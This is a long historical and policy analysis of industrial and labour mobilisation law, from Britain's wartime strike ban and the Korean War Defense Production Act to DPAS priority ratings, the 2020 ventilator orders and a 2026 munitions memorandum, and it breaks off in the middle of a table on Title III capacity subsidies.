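The ban was hard to enforce against large groups. In January 1942 miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent struck over pay for an unusually difficult coal face. The government prosecuted 1,050 of them. Magistrates jailed three union officials and fined the rest, but the strike ended only after the company agreed to make up the disputed earnings. The Home Secretary then had the officials released. By May only nine miners had paid their fines, and the authorities made no arrests because the prisons had no room for a thousand men.

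The government brought 109 prosecutions under the order during the war, while more than 6,500 stoppages began between 1941 and 1944. Britain lost an average of 1.9 million working days a year to strikes in 1939–1945, compared with 5.4 million in 1914–1918. The loss rose to 3.7 million days in 1944, nearly half of it from a wave of coal strikes over pay. Parker credits the lower wartime average mostly to workers and unions, and partly to compulsory arbitration. He doubts that there would have been many more stoppages if Bevin had never made strikes illegal.

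### American controls without a national service law

President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission on 18 April 1942, just over four months after Pearl Harbor, with Paul McNutt as its chairman. The Commission could not order a civilian to take a job, so it relied on indirect pressure. Draft boards could defer men in essential work, and a man who left such a job risked being drafted. In areas short of labour, a worker leaving an essential plant needed a release before another employer would hire him. From July 1944 employers generally had to hire men through the public employment service or another approved channel, which sent them to urgent work first.

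Employment ceilings limited how many people less urgent plants could employ, so that workers who left would be available for more important ones. These rules restricted employers' hiring, and a worker could still stay at home. In an industry with a labour shortage the government could also get more hours from the people already there. In February 1943 Roosevelt ordered a minimum 48-hour week, which the Commission applied in areas where workers were scarce. (Russia's wartime labour rules of 2022 also provide for longer hours.)

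Longer hours quickly made up for much of the loss of workers. The War Production Board reported that employment in the steel industry fell 10 per cent in 1944, but total hours worked fell less than 2 per cent and output rose. In anthracite mining, the average week increased from 38.8 to 41.5 hours during the year, more than offsetting the loss of 3,500 workers. But plants that tried a 10-hour day found that tired workers had more accidents and missed more shifts, and the Board concluded that six eight-hour days a week were best for most work.

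Absenteeism was higher in ten months of 1944 than in the same months of 1943. But fewer workers quit manufacturing jobs in eight months of 1944 than a year earlier, and most workers who left war jobs took other war jobs. The United States lost roughly 13.5 million working days to strikes in 1943 and 8.7 million in 1944. With a civilian workforce about three times Britain's, it lost more days per worker than Britain in 1943 but fewer in 1944, even though Britain had banned most strikes.

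Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again a year later. The House passed a bill on 1 February 1945 to control the jobs of men aged 18 to 45, but the Senate rejected a compromise version on 3 April, five weeks before Germany surrendered. Unions and business groups had both opposed compulsion, and the case for it weakened as victory approached. American law still contains no general power to direct civilian workers.

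### Did compulsion move workers faster?

The timing of British recruitment is the best evidence that voluntary methods could work quickly. In the table below, the munitions workforce includes metals, engineering, vehicles, shipbuilding, chemicals and explosives. The figures for directions exclude building workers, whom officials directed in much larger numbers.

| Year to June | Growth in British munitions workforce | Directions outside building |
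|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 453,000 | – |
| 1941 | 681,000 | 2,369 (to July 1941) |
| 1942 | 750,000 | 23,001 (from August 1941) |
| 1943 | 243,000 | 70,804 |

In the year to June 1941 munitions industries gained 681,000 workers, although the government issued hardly any directions to workers and began registration only near the end of that period. Patriotism after the fall of France and higher pay probably both played a large part. Average weekly earnings in July 1941 were 42 per cent above October 1938, partly because people worked longer hours. The government had also cut supplies to civilian industries, which left their workers looking for jobs.

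In the United States, foundries struggled to recruit because the work was hot and dirty and paid less than aircraft or shipbuilding, so in 1944 officials approved more than 1,000 wage increases for foundry workers. The War Production Board reported that new incentive pay schemes, covering about a million workers in various industries, raised output per hour by an average of 40 per cent in 90 days. That figure came from reports on the schemes themselves and may overstate what bonuses alone achieved.

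Compulsion was more important than the small number of directions suggests. Parker argues that the power worked mainly as a threat, because people at an interview often accepted a job knowing that an officer could order them into it. This threat could explain part of the growth in women's munitions work after registration began. The number of women employed rose from 1.1 million in June 1941 to 1.9 million in June 1943, and for most of that time unmarried women in their twenties knew that the state could call them up. But the number had already more than doubled in the previous two years, when there was no such threat.

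Direct orders probably did save time in building, where the evidence for compulsion is stronger. Officials issued 762,041 directions to building and civil engineering workers, about 70 per cent of the total, often sending them to isolated airfields and army camps. Some people received more than one. Higher wages could have attracted men to these sites, but the men might have left again for work nearer home, and each site needed them for only a limited time.

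Britain was also less able than the United States to wait for volunteers. In June 1943 about 21 per cent of its working population was in the armed forces and another 23 per cent was making equipment and supplies for them. The American forces averaged 11.4 million people in 1944, roughly a sixth of the labour force. Hancock and Gowing, in a chapter also called *Manpower*, caution that Britain could mobilise so fully partly because the Dominions and the United States sent it supplies. Labour controls alone therefore do not explain its high share of war workers.

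Bevin's critics thought that directing workers earlier would have given essential factories more workers sooner. Parker replies that output would have fallen again if those workers had been badly housed or unhappy. This is plausible, but officials from Bevin's ministry helped him with the book, and he has no group of workers who were directed early to compare with the rest. Directions could also send people where they weren't needed. Hansard records that the Ministry ordered a cost accountant back to the War Office when ten accountants there were about to lose their jobs.

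When higher pay failed to fill jobs quickly enough, the Americans used a form of compulsion. In 1944 the Army released soldiers to some critical industries to do heavy jobs for which few civilians were available. Despite these shortages, the War Production Board reported that most war programmes met their schedules that year. A national service law might have helped foundries and similar plants, but by then it could have done little to speed up American production as a whole.

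## The Korean War and the first Defense Production Act, 1950–1953

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. American troops were soon fighting there, but the priority and allocation laws of the Second World War had expired. In 1917 and 1941 the government had its main industrial powers before the country went to war, but in 1950 Congress had to grant new ones, which became law 75 days after the invasion.

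### From invasion to a working system

President Harry Truman asked Congress for new powers on 19 July and signed the Defense Production Act on 8 September. Time's *Marching Orders* describes how, in the meantime, he used his existing powers to tighten federal housing credit so that more lumber, steel and aluminium could go to war production. The tighter credit at first caused a rush to buy homes.

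Within days of the signing, the Commerce Department set up the National Production Authority to run priorities and allocations. Truman otherwise made little use of the Act, because many of his officials feared that controls would harm the economy and public confidence. He left coordination to the National Security Resources Board, which Congress had created in 1947 to plan for mobilization. According to Bell, the board had never found a clear mission or produced a policy paper.

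China's entry into the war in late November changed Truman's mind. On 16 December he declared a national emergency and created the Office of Defense Mobilization. Its director, Charles Wilson of General Electric, had overseen production schedules at the War Production Board and now supervised 19 agencies.

The table counts from the declaration of war in April 1917, the attack on Pearl Harbor and the invasion of South Korea.

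| Step | First World War | Second World War | Korean War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority power in force | 10 months before | 17 months before | 75 days after |
| One official in charge of production | 332 days after | 40 days after | 174 days after |
| Controlled Materials Plan in force | – | 571 days after | 371 days after |
| Time from allocation power to the Plan | – | 25 months | under 10 months |

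Officials rationed metal sooner than in the Second World War because they could copy a tested method. The comparison makes them look slightly faster than they were, since the Controlled Materials Plan at first covered only defence production. They could also have started earlier. Truman waited until the Act had been in force for 99 days to put Wilson in charge, mostly by choice.

### The seven titles

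The dates in the table come from Levin, except the one for consumer credit, which comes from the U.S. Code as reproduced by Justia.

| Title | What it allowed | End |
|---|---|---|
| I. Priorities and allocations | Making firms accept defence orders and fill them first; allocating materials and facilities; banning hoarding | In use today |
| II. Requisition | Taking equipment, materials and facilities, with compensation | 30 June 1953 |
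| III. Expansion of capacity | Loans and loan guarantees; buying raw materials; putting government equipment in private plants | In use today |
| IV. Prices and wages | Price ceilings and limits on pay | 30 April 1953 |
| V. Labour disputes | Calling voluntary conferences of employers and unions | 30 April 1953 |
| VI. Credit | Limits on consumer credit and on credit for new construction | Consumer credit 30 June 1952, the rest 30 June 1953 |
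| VII. General provisions | Collecting information from firms; voluntary agreements; hiring business executives | In use today |

As first enacted, the *Defense Production Act of 1950* placed strict conditions on requisition. The president had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. An owner who rejected the government's price received 75 per cent of it promptly and could sue for more.

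Under Title IV, if the president set a price ceiling on a product, he also had to stabilize wages in the industry that made it. Title V gave him no way to stop a strike. Title VII protected firms from liability for damages when obeying an order made them break another contract.

Congress granted these powers for only a short time. Titles IV, V and VI were to end on 30 June 1951. The other four would run for another year, but only to complete defence contracts the government had already signed. The revived Controlled Materials Plan began on 1 July 1951, so it depended on Congress renewing the Act.

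### Rationing metal again

The National Production Authority began with general cuts in civilian use of metals. It reduced copper for non-defence products by 15 per cent in January and February 1951 and by 20 per cent in March, Time reported, and it also cut zinc and nickel. From April, makers of cars, stoves and televisions had to use 20 per cent less steel than in the first half of 1950, and from July 30 per cent less, according to another Time report.

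These cuts freed metal, but to decide which arms plant should get it, officials relied on what *Time* called a "tangle of stopgap priorities". Dorn (2024), in *Red gold*, a study of copper in these years, finds that the lighter controls quickly proved inadequate and all but forced planners to adopt the Controlled Materials Plan.

From 1 July, the Authority again gave defence programmes quarterly quotas of steel, copper and aluminium. It spared small users the paperwork. Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951) reports that a research laboratory could certify its own need for up to five tons of carbon steel and 300 pounds of stainless steel a quarter. Civilian manufacturers at first had to buy whatever metal was left, but they could not compete with arms makers for it, so Wilson extended the Plan to them too. The wartime version had covered essential civilian programmes from the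 start.

### Weapons now, and factories for a larger war

American planners wanted weapons for Korea and Europe, and an industry ready for a much larger war with the Soviet Union. A planning paper in the State Department's files proposed keeping production lines in use for several years, so that industry could expand quickly for total war by the time the slowest items were being produced in quantity. Wilson therefore wanted to build new defence plants alongside the civilian economy rather than convert the car factories. He promised that the country would still make more cars in 1951 than in 1948.

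Tax relief paid for much of the new capacity. As in 1940, a firm with a certificate of necessity could deduct the cost of a plant over five years. Officials now issued certificates against expansion goals, and set more than 200 such goals during the Korean build-up. According to the Commerce Department's explanation in the Senate Finance Committee's *Rapid Amortization of Emergency Facilities* (1957), officials estimated what the armed forces, war industries and a minimal civilian economy would need under wartime conditions, and set a goal wherever supply would fall short. A firm could thus get tax relief for capacity that the fighting in Korea did not require.

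After Eisenhower became president, Time reported that companies had used fast write-offs for about $31 billion of plant and equipment since 1951. They would have built some of this anyway. The Treasury told the Senate committee in 1957 that the write-offs cost a great deal of revenue and gave some firms an unfair advantage. It thought using them to speed up construction of general-purpose plants was "neither fair nor logical".

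The government had fewer alternatives than in 1940. The Act barred the president from creating new corporations to carry out Title III, which ruled out another Defense Plant Corporation. Bell adds that the 1951 renewal prevented the government from building and operating defence plants itself. The government could still buy materials, and in August 1951 Truman announced a separate agency to buy them (Truman Library, 1951).

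Total investment in new plant and equipment rose from $17.8 billion in 1950 to $24.1 billion in 1952. Shortly after the armistice of July 1953, steel production was 25 per cent above its 1950 level and 38 per cent above its wartime peak. Planners expected new plants in Illinois, California and Tennessee to help double the supply of aluminium from its 1950 level. The steel figures measure output, so they don't show how much spare capacity the policy had created.

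Military deliveries reached $8 billion in the second quarter of 1952, six times the rate of June 1950. Each month, factories were then making more than 800 military aircraft, three times as many as in 1950, and over 300 M47 tanks. Planners expected deliveries to peak at $10.5 billion a quarter in 1953 and stay there through 1954. Military spending had more than tripled, and that money would have raised output considerably under almost any system of control, though Bell treats the growth as a success for the mobilization plan.

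The build-up was slow partly by design. In mid-1951 Wilson's office brought forward the most urgent items and postponed others, some into 1955. A shortage of machine tools caused further, unplanned delays. Most of the tools left from the Second World War could not make parts for jet engines or guided missiles, and by the summer of 1951 toolmakers had a 22-month backlog. They resisted expanding output because of the government's price ceilings, so the controls in Title IV were slowing production that Titles I and III were meant to speed up. Officials eased the shortage by pooling orders for tools.

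### The steel seizure

Price and wage controls also helped cause the steel dispute of 1952. The steelworkers' contracts were due to expire on 31 December 1951. The companies refused to raise wages unless the government let them charge more for steel, but Truman thought their profits could absorb a reasonable wage increase. On 22 December he referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which advised on pay under Title IV. The union kept its members at work while the Board deliberated.

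In March the Board recommended a raise of 26 cents an hour. The companies said they would need another $12 a ton to pay for it, far more than the price rules allowed. Wilson thought the raise too generous and resigned. On 4 April the union called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

A few hours before that deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again on 21 April, and Congress took no action.

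The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled against the government on 30 April, but an appeal court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. The seizure had lasted 55 days.

The steelworkers then struck for 53 days. Truman helped the two sides reach a settlement on 24 July that raised workers' pay and benefits by 21.5 cents an hour and let the companies raise prices by $5.20 a ton. His economic advisers estimated that the strike had reduced output by about 20 million tons of steel and 520,000 cars. Steel stocks were dangerously low by mid-July, even though officials had tightened rationing. But the strike did less damage than the administration had feared, which weakens the government's claim in court that even a brief stoppage would endanger the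 nation.

### The routes Truman did not take

The best-known alternative was the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. It let the president appoint a board of inquiry and then seek a court order to stop a strike for 80 days, including time for workers to vote on the employers' final offer. Congress had passed the act over Truman's veto, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes. His lawyers argued that the Wage Stabilization Board had served the same purpose, and the union had delayed its strike for 99 days. Even so, an injunction in early April could have kept the mills open until late June, several weeks longer than the seizure did.

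Two other statutes allowed the government to take property. Under the draft law, it could place a compulsory order with a steel company and seize the plant if the company failed to fill the order. Under Title II of the Defense Production Act, which Congress had extended to condemnation in 1951, it could go to court to take ownership or temporary use of the mills. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either law, and its lawyers called the Title II procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

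That excuse is not very convincing. The union had first given notice of a strike 112 days before the seizure, and in 1943 the Army had taken possession of land at Hanford in 15 days under a wartime law. But condemning most of an industry would have been far harder than condemning farms, and the government would have had to pay for it.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In the main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black reasoned that President Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. Black held that Truman's position as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, and that only Congress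 could make such a policy. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues dissented, arguing that the military and economic emergency justified the seizure.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought that a president's power varied with what Congress had done. He described three situations:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and all that Congress can delegate.
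2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own authority in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then at "its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if Congress had no right to control the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group. The government had conceded that it had no authorization from Congress, and Congress had already laid down other procedures in the draft law, Title II and the Taft-Hartley Act. The government cited Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation plant in 1941 as a precedent. Jackson had been attorney general at the time, but he found the two cases decisively different and added that a judge was not bound by what he had argued as an advocate.

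### After the controls lapsed

Congress had been weakening the Act since 1951, when business groups denounced wider controls as "un-American". After the steel dispute, many members of the House opposed renewing it at all. Dwight Eisenhower, who had campaigned against direct controls, became president in January 1953. By then inflation had eased, arms production was meeting current needs, and ceasefire talks were under way. Congress let Titles II, IV, V and VI expire that spring and summer.

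The Youngstown decision still prevents a president from taking over a factory merely because its output is essential to defence. Declaring an emergency or sending troops into combat does not give a president that power, since Truman had done both. The decision does not restrict priority orders that stay within Title I, because Congress has authorized them. Congress could restore the power of requisition, permanently or for a single crisis. The draft law still lets the government seize a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order.

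The law is less certain where Congress has not dealt with a particular kind of seizure. According to Fisher, only Black and William Douglas insisted in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that a president must have specific authority, so seven of the nine justices left some room for action without it. A government lawyer might argue today that the expiry of Title II left Congress silent on requisition, which would put a new seizure in Jackson's second group. The owner could answer that Congress deliberately gave up the power and still provides other procedures. The owner probably has the better case under Jackson's reasoning, since Jackson relied on similar procedures to place Truman's order in the third group.

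## Priority orders and industry agreements after Korea, 1953–2026

Congress let requisition and price controls lapse in 1953 but kept renewing the priority power. That year the smaller Defense Materials System replaced the Controlled Materials Plan, reserving metal for defence orders and leaving civilian manufacturers to buy the rest. The current rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), date from 1984.

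Presidents have delegated the priority power, so officials do not need White House approval to give an order a priority rating. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, put the Commerce Department in charge of industrial goods and let it authorize other departments to assign ratings. The health department handles medical supplies, and other departments handle energy, food, water and civil transport.

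Rewriting the rules can be slow. Congress called for new standards on priorities and allocations in September 2009, but Commerce's version did not take effect until 15 September 2014, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The delay did little harm because officials could keep rating orders under the old rules.

### How a rated order works

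According to the Department of Commerce's guide for firms, *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025), a rated order has four parts: a priority rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is certified for national defence use. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. If any part is missing, the order is unrated, and a firm that puts it ahead of other customers' orders has no protection against those customers' claims.

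The rating consists of DO or DX followed by a symbol for the programme, so a contract for military aircraft might be rated DO-A1 or DX-A1. A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over unrated orders. The programme symbol doesn't affect priority. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that outranks both ratings.

A firm has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can shorten either deadline to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or to 6 hours if it has already struck. The firm must normally accept the order, but it may refuse if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or if it does not supply the product. It must refuse a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It may not set a later date because of unrated orders it has already accepted.

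Suppose a foundry pours 10 castings a week. It has promised 20 to a radar maker under a DO order and 20 to a pump maker under an unrated order, all by the end of week 4. A missile maker now asks for 30 by the same date.

| Missile maker's rating (invented example) | Missile castings complete | Radar castings complete | Pump castings complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 7 | Week 4 | Week 4 |
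| DO | Week 5 | Week 4 | Week 7 |
| DX | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 7 |
| DX, when the radar order is also DX | Week 5 | Week 4 | Week 7 |

The foundry pours 70 castings in seven weeks in every case. With a DO rating, the missile maker gets its castings two weeks sooner and the pump maker waits longer, but the radar maker's earlier DO order still comes first. With a DX rating, the missile maker gets its castings another week sooner, unless the radar maker also has a DX rating.

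When accepted orders with the same rating conflict, the firm first fills the one with the earlier delivery date. In 1942 suppliers had to take top-rated orders in the sequence they arrived. The modern rule makes more sense, but it cannot stop the DX rating from losing its value if too many programmes get it.

The firm must pass the same rating on to its American suppliers, but it can leave the rating off a small order if the goods will arrive on time anyway. An order counts as small if it is below $125,000 or half of a limit used in federal purchasing, whichever is greater. Ratings have no legal force outside the United States, so a part that comes only from abroad can delay a DX programme as easily as any other programme.

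Some limits on ratings address problems from the Second World War. A firm may not use a rating to buy more than it needs or to buy supplies before it needs them, as shipyards did when they stored steel for 18 months. It also needs special permission to use a rating for production equipment or plant expansion, as it does under the health department's rules.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison under the Defense Production Act. The regulations also rest on the draft law, which allows up to $50,000 and three years. Such fines are trivial for a large contractor, and the fear of losing government business probably matters more. A provision Congress enacted in 1950 still protects firms from damages claims if they follow the rules.

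### Routine ratings and publicized invocations

The Defense Department puts a DO rating on almost everything it buys, but many of these ratings probably have no effect. A supplier has to change its schedule only if it would otherwise miss a rated order's delivery date, and a supplier that works mainly for the military may have no unrated orders to delay.

The secretary or deputy secretary of defense decides which programmes get the DX rating, and few do. When Commerce updated its regulation, it stopped using DX-A4, the rating for top-priority tanks and vehicles, as an example because nobody was using that rating. According to the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), Commerce replaced the example with DX-A2, a more common rating, in which A2 stands for missiles.

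When a president publicly "invokes" the Act, the word can refer to any of several powers. He may be telling a department to compel a particular firm, as with General Motors in 2020. He may be approving financial aid, as in April 2026, when President Trump invoked the Act to finance natural gas supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Or he may be letting competing firms talk to each other, as in the munitions case of June 2026.

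### Armoured vehicles for Iraq

The best-known modern DX rating went to mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy trucks whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007 and approved the rating in early June. Manufacturers were delivering fewer than 100 a month at the time and more than 1,000 a month by December.

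The DX rating could help because armour steel and heavy tyres were scarce and many of the other buyers were also military programmes. A DO rating would have given MRAP makers the same priority as those programmes, whereas the DX rating put them ahead. Other military vehicles presumably waited longer for steel as a result.

Output would have risen steeply even without the priority rating. The Marine Corps had signed contracts with nine manufacturers in January 2007 and was ordering vehicles before it had finished testing them. Congress provided billions of dollars. The designs used proven parts, and one of the largest early orders went at the end of May to the truck maker Navistar, which could build on a commercial chassis. Most of this was under way before the rating could have affected any deliveries. Steel and tyres would probably have limited output later in the year, so the rating probably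 helped mainly by letting production climb higher in the autumn.

The longest delay was the 27 months between February 2005, when Marine officers in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 such vehicles, and Gates's decision to give the programme priority. Officials had the power to rate the orders throughout that time but had not decided to use it. They had likewise not decided to use their authority in 1917, when Newton Baker halted the powder contract.

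### Ventilators in the pandemic

The General Motors ventilator contract is easier to date than almost any other use of the Act, because each step was public.

| Step in 2020 | Date | Days after the emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency | 13 March | 0 |
| Executive order on medical supplies | 18 March | 5 |
| General Motors and Ventec announce that they will work together | 20 March | 7 |
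| President Trump directs the health department to compel General Motors | 27 March | 14 |
| Contract for 30,000 ventilators | 8 April | 26 |
| First deliveries | mid-April | about 35 |
| Contract deadline for the first 6,132 | 1 June | 80 |
| Last deliveries | about 1 September | about 172 |

The executive order gave the health secretary the power to assign priority ratings to orders for medical supplies and to allocate those supplies. On 27 March, Trump directed him to use this power to make General Motors accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. Trump complained that the company was wasting time in negotiations.

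By then General Motors had been working for at least a week with Ventec, a small company that already had an approved ventilator. General Motors had begun finding suppliers for hundreds of parts and had chosen a factory in Kokomo, Indiana. Hours before the directive, the two companies announced that they would build ventilators there and expected to ship the first ones in April. They shipped them roughly on schedule, so the order probably did not speed up the first deliveries by much.

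The directive may also have helped end the disagreement between the government and General Motors over price and quantity, since they signed a contract 12 days later. A firm order for 30,000 machines gave suppliers a reason to expand. The rating could also put General Motors ahead of other buyers for parts. But on 2 April Trump told the health department to help six other manufacturers get ventilator supplies under the Act, and where firms used the same suppliers with the same rating, none had an advantage over the others.

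Even this fast programme was late for the wave of infections that prompted it. General Motors had delivered only a small number of ventilators when hospital admissions first peaked in April, and most of the 30,000 went into the national stockpile. By the end of August the government was cancelling other ventilator contracts because it had enough. An earlier directive could have saved at most the two weeks after the emergency declaration, and General Motors was already working during one of those weeks.

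The powers were also hard to administer. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress had pressed the administration to use them sooner. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage them, which may have added to confusion among federal agencies.

### Vaccines and the customers who waited

Officials reported that the government had put priority ratings on 18 vaccine supply contracts by the end of 2020. The ratings applied to more orders than this count includes, because each contractor passed its rating on to suppliers of vials, filters and chemicals. The count also does not measure how many of those suppliers would have delivered on time without a rating.

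The clearest example of harm to other customers is Tepezza, the thyroid eye drug whose bottling slots at Catalent went to a vaccine. In December 2020 its owner, Horizon Therapeutics, warned of a shortage. Patients take the drug as eight infusions, three weeks apart, so a gap in supply could interrupt current patients' treatment and delay new patients. Sales fell from roughly $340 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021, and supply resumed that spring.

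The Act protected Catalent from a claim for breaking its contract, but it gave neither Horizon nor the patients any compensation. Officials had no good way to weigh one use against another, though few people would object to bottling vaccines first during a pandemic. A rating passes from firm to firm without anyone in government seeing which orders it displaces. The disruption to Tepezza became public because the drug was the main product of a company with shareholders to inform. A similar disruption at a small maker of laboratory supplies might have gone unnoticed.

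### Letting competitors plan together

Rival firms sometimes cannot safely discuss a shared problem. If two missile makers depend on the same supplier of rocket fuel, they risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing on how much each will buy. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows such discussions under a voluntary agreement, which the government must sponsor and supervise.

Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, a legal primer, describes the process:

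1. The president finds that conditions may threaten national defence and delegates the power to a department.
2. The department consults the antitrust authorities and industry, and holds meetings to develop an agreement.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, decides whether the agreement is necessary and whether anything less harmful to competition would do.
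4. The agreement takes effect, and the attorney general reports on it every year to Congress and the president.

Firms then have a defence against antitrust claims if they followed the agreement and did not purposely break the law. No published court decision has tested how far this defence extends. The process also creates a public record. The department must announce a meeting to develop an agreement at least seven days ahead. The regulations, as reproduced on the government's eCFR website, also require a verbatim transcript, which goes to the attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission and FEMA.

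During the pandemic, FEMA sponsored an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. It took effect in August 2020, about five months after the emergency began, which was too late for the first shortage of masks and ventilators. Firms were still meeting under it a year later (Federal Register, 2021), so such an agreement can help in a long emergency.

In 2025 the Energy Department completed the same process for nuclear fuel in about seven months. President Trump ordered the department in May to seek voluntary agreements. It published its rules on 25 August, according to FR Tracker, an index of official notices, and then called a public meeting for 23 October. Before the end of the year, the Justice Department found that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, which allowed the agreement to take effect.

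Most of the Act's other powers had lapsed when the department called that meeting. Section 708 is one of the few provisions without a sunset date, so a department can keep working on an agreement when Congress is late renewing the rest.

### The munitions memorandum of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum finding that limited capacity, fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks could impair the supply of munitions. It delegates the power to make voluntary agreements under section 708 to the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary (Federal Register, 2026). The memorandum places no orders, provides no money and contains no agreement. The secretary must still consult the antitrust authorities and obtain approval.

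The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February and had used large numbers of missiles. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapons supplies* (2026) called the move a marked escalation of efforts to refill the stockpiles. The war worsened the shortage, but Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, had begun work on a voluntary agreement in September 2025, five months before the fighting started. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) quoted him as saying, "It's not a sudden shift, it's taken us nine months to make this work." The statute had provided this power all along, so the delay was administrative. The war evidently did not shorten it much, since the president signed only after more than three months of fighting.

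In *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, Roque (2026) quotes Cadenazzi as saying that companies could "communicate and work together, essentially collude". He wanted them to discuss rocket motors, electronics and ammonium perchlorate, which supplies oxygen in solid rocket fuel, and later ordinary items such as tyres. To these topics, Edwards (2026), in *Michael Cadenazzi*, adds workforce training, engineering, and the certification and qualification of parts.

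Discussions between companies may save the most time in qualification, the testing that shows a new supplier's motor performs as required before it can go into a missile. If rival companies could share test data or agree on common standards, a supplier might qualify once for several missiles instead of repeating much of the work for each. By discussing shortages, companies could also discover that two programmes depend on the same future output. But making more ammonium perchlorate would still require new capacity, and firms may withhold what they know from competitors even when the law lets them share it.

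Defense One describes two arrangements that the Pentagon already has as similar to a munitions agreement. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the government can call on commercial airlines. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, American ship owners offer their vessels and get preference for military cargoes in peacetime. Both give the military access to existing aircraft and ships. They offer little guide to how well a munitions agreement would work, because it would have to help firms make more than they can now.

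No munitions agreement seems to have taken effect since June. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a meeting to develop one, and the Justice Department does not appear to have published the required finding. If the process took as long as the Energy Department's did after the president's order, an agreement would come around January 2027, about 16 months after Cadenazzi began.

The Pentagon meanwhile relied on contracts and direct requests. On 5 August Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg identified 16 critical programmes and gave companies three weeks to propose faster deliveries. Military Times' *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (2026) reported that nearly four weeks after the deadline, the department had not disclosed how many companies had answered or what they had offered. Lockheed Martin received a $35.3 billion contract in June for THAAD missile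 interceptors and a $58.6 billion contract in July for PAC-3 interceptors, which the Patriot system uses. Each contract runs for seven years, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

One of the fastest reported results needed no antitrust protection, because it involved only buying parts from another firm, which is ordinary business. Lockheed announced in September that GM Defense, a branch of General Motors, had delivered its first housing components for a PAC-3 missile 22 days after the two signed a production contract. Lockheed said such parts could traditionally take months or years. This is the company's own account of a first delivery, and it is little evidence of the rate of output. Still, Lockheed could arrange the delivery by hiring a car maker with casting and machining skills to spare. A voluntary agreement matters only where direct competitors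 have to coordinate.

The shortage is larger than such coordination could quickly relieve. Military Times reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left at the end of July, compared with about 2,330 when the war began. The center estimated that the newest Patriot interceptor takes about 42 months to produce and a THAAD interceptor 53. Gulf News reports plans to raise capacity from roughly 600 PAC-3 interceptors a year to 2,000 by 2030, with solid rocket motors as the biggest constraint. Northrop Grumman has become a second supplier of PAC-3 motors. If those motors then arrive sooner, the new supplier and the long contracts will explain much of the gain, and a voluntary agreement that took effect in 2027 could have contributed only to improvements after that.

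## Paying firms to add capacity under Title III, 1950–2026

When a shortage comes from a lack of factory capacity, as it does with solid rocket motors, the government can use Title III of the Defense Production Act to take on some of the cost or risk of adding more. Priority ratings and voluntary agreements can't pay for a new factory. The government uses Title III to try to make a plant worth building for the firm, which usually owns it, whereas the Defense Plant Corporation owned the factories it paid for in the Second World War.

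### The instruments

The government can lend a firm money directly. It can also guarantee a loan from a private bank, covering the bank if the firm fails to repay. Either method suits a plant that should cover its costs once it is running but that the firm can't otherwise finance.

Section 303 of the Act allows purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. In a purchase, the government buys materials now, or buys equipment and installs it in a private plant. In a purchase commitment, it promises to buy future output, often at a set price. A subsidy is money the firm doesn't have to repay.

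A guaranteed price can change a firm's decision more than a grant can. Suppose a metal refinery would cost $100 million and make 1,000 tonnes a year for ten years, at a running cost of $30,000 a tonne. The owner thinks the market price is equally likely to be $55,000 or $30,000 throughout, and wants a return of 10 per cent a year. At that rate, $1 a year for ten years is worth $6.14 today, so

value of the plant today = 6.14 × 1,000 × (price − $30,000) − $100 million.

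| Government support (invented plant) | Value if market price is $55,000 | Value if market price is $30,000 | Average |
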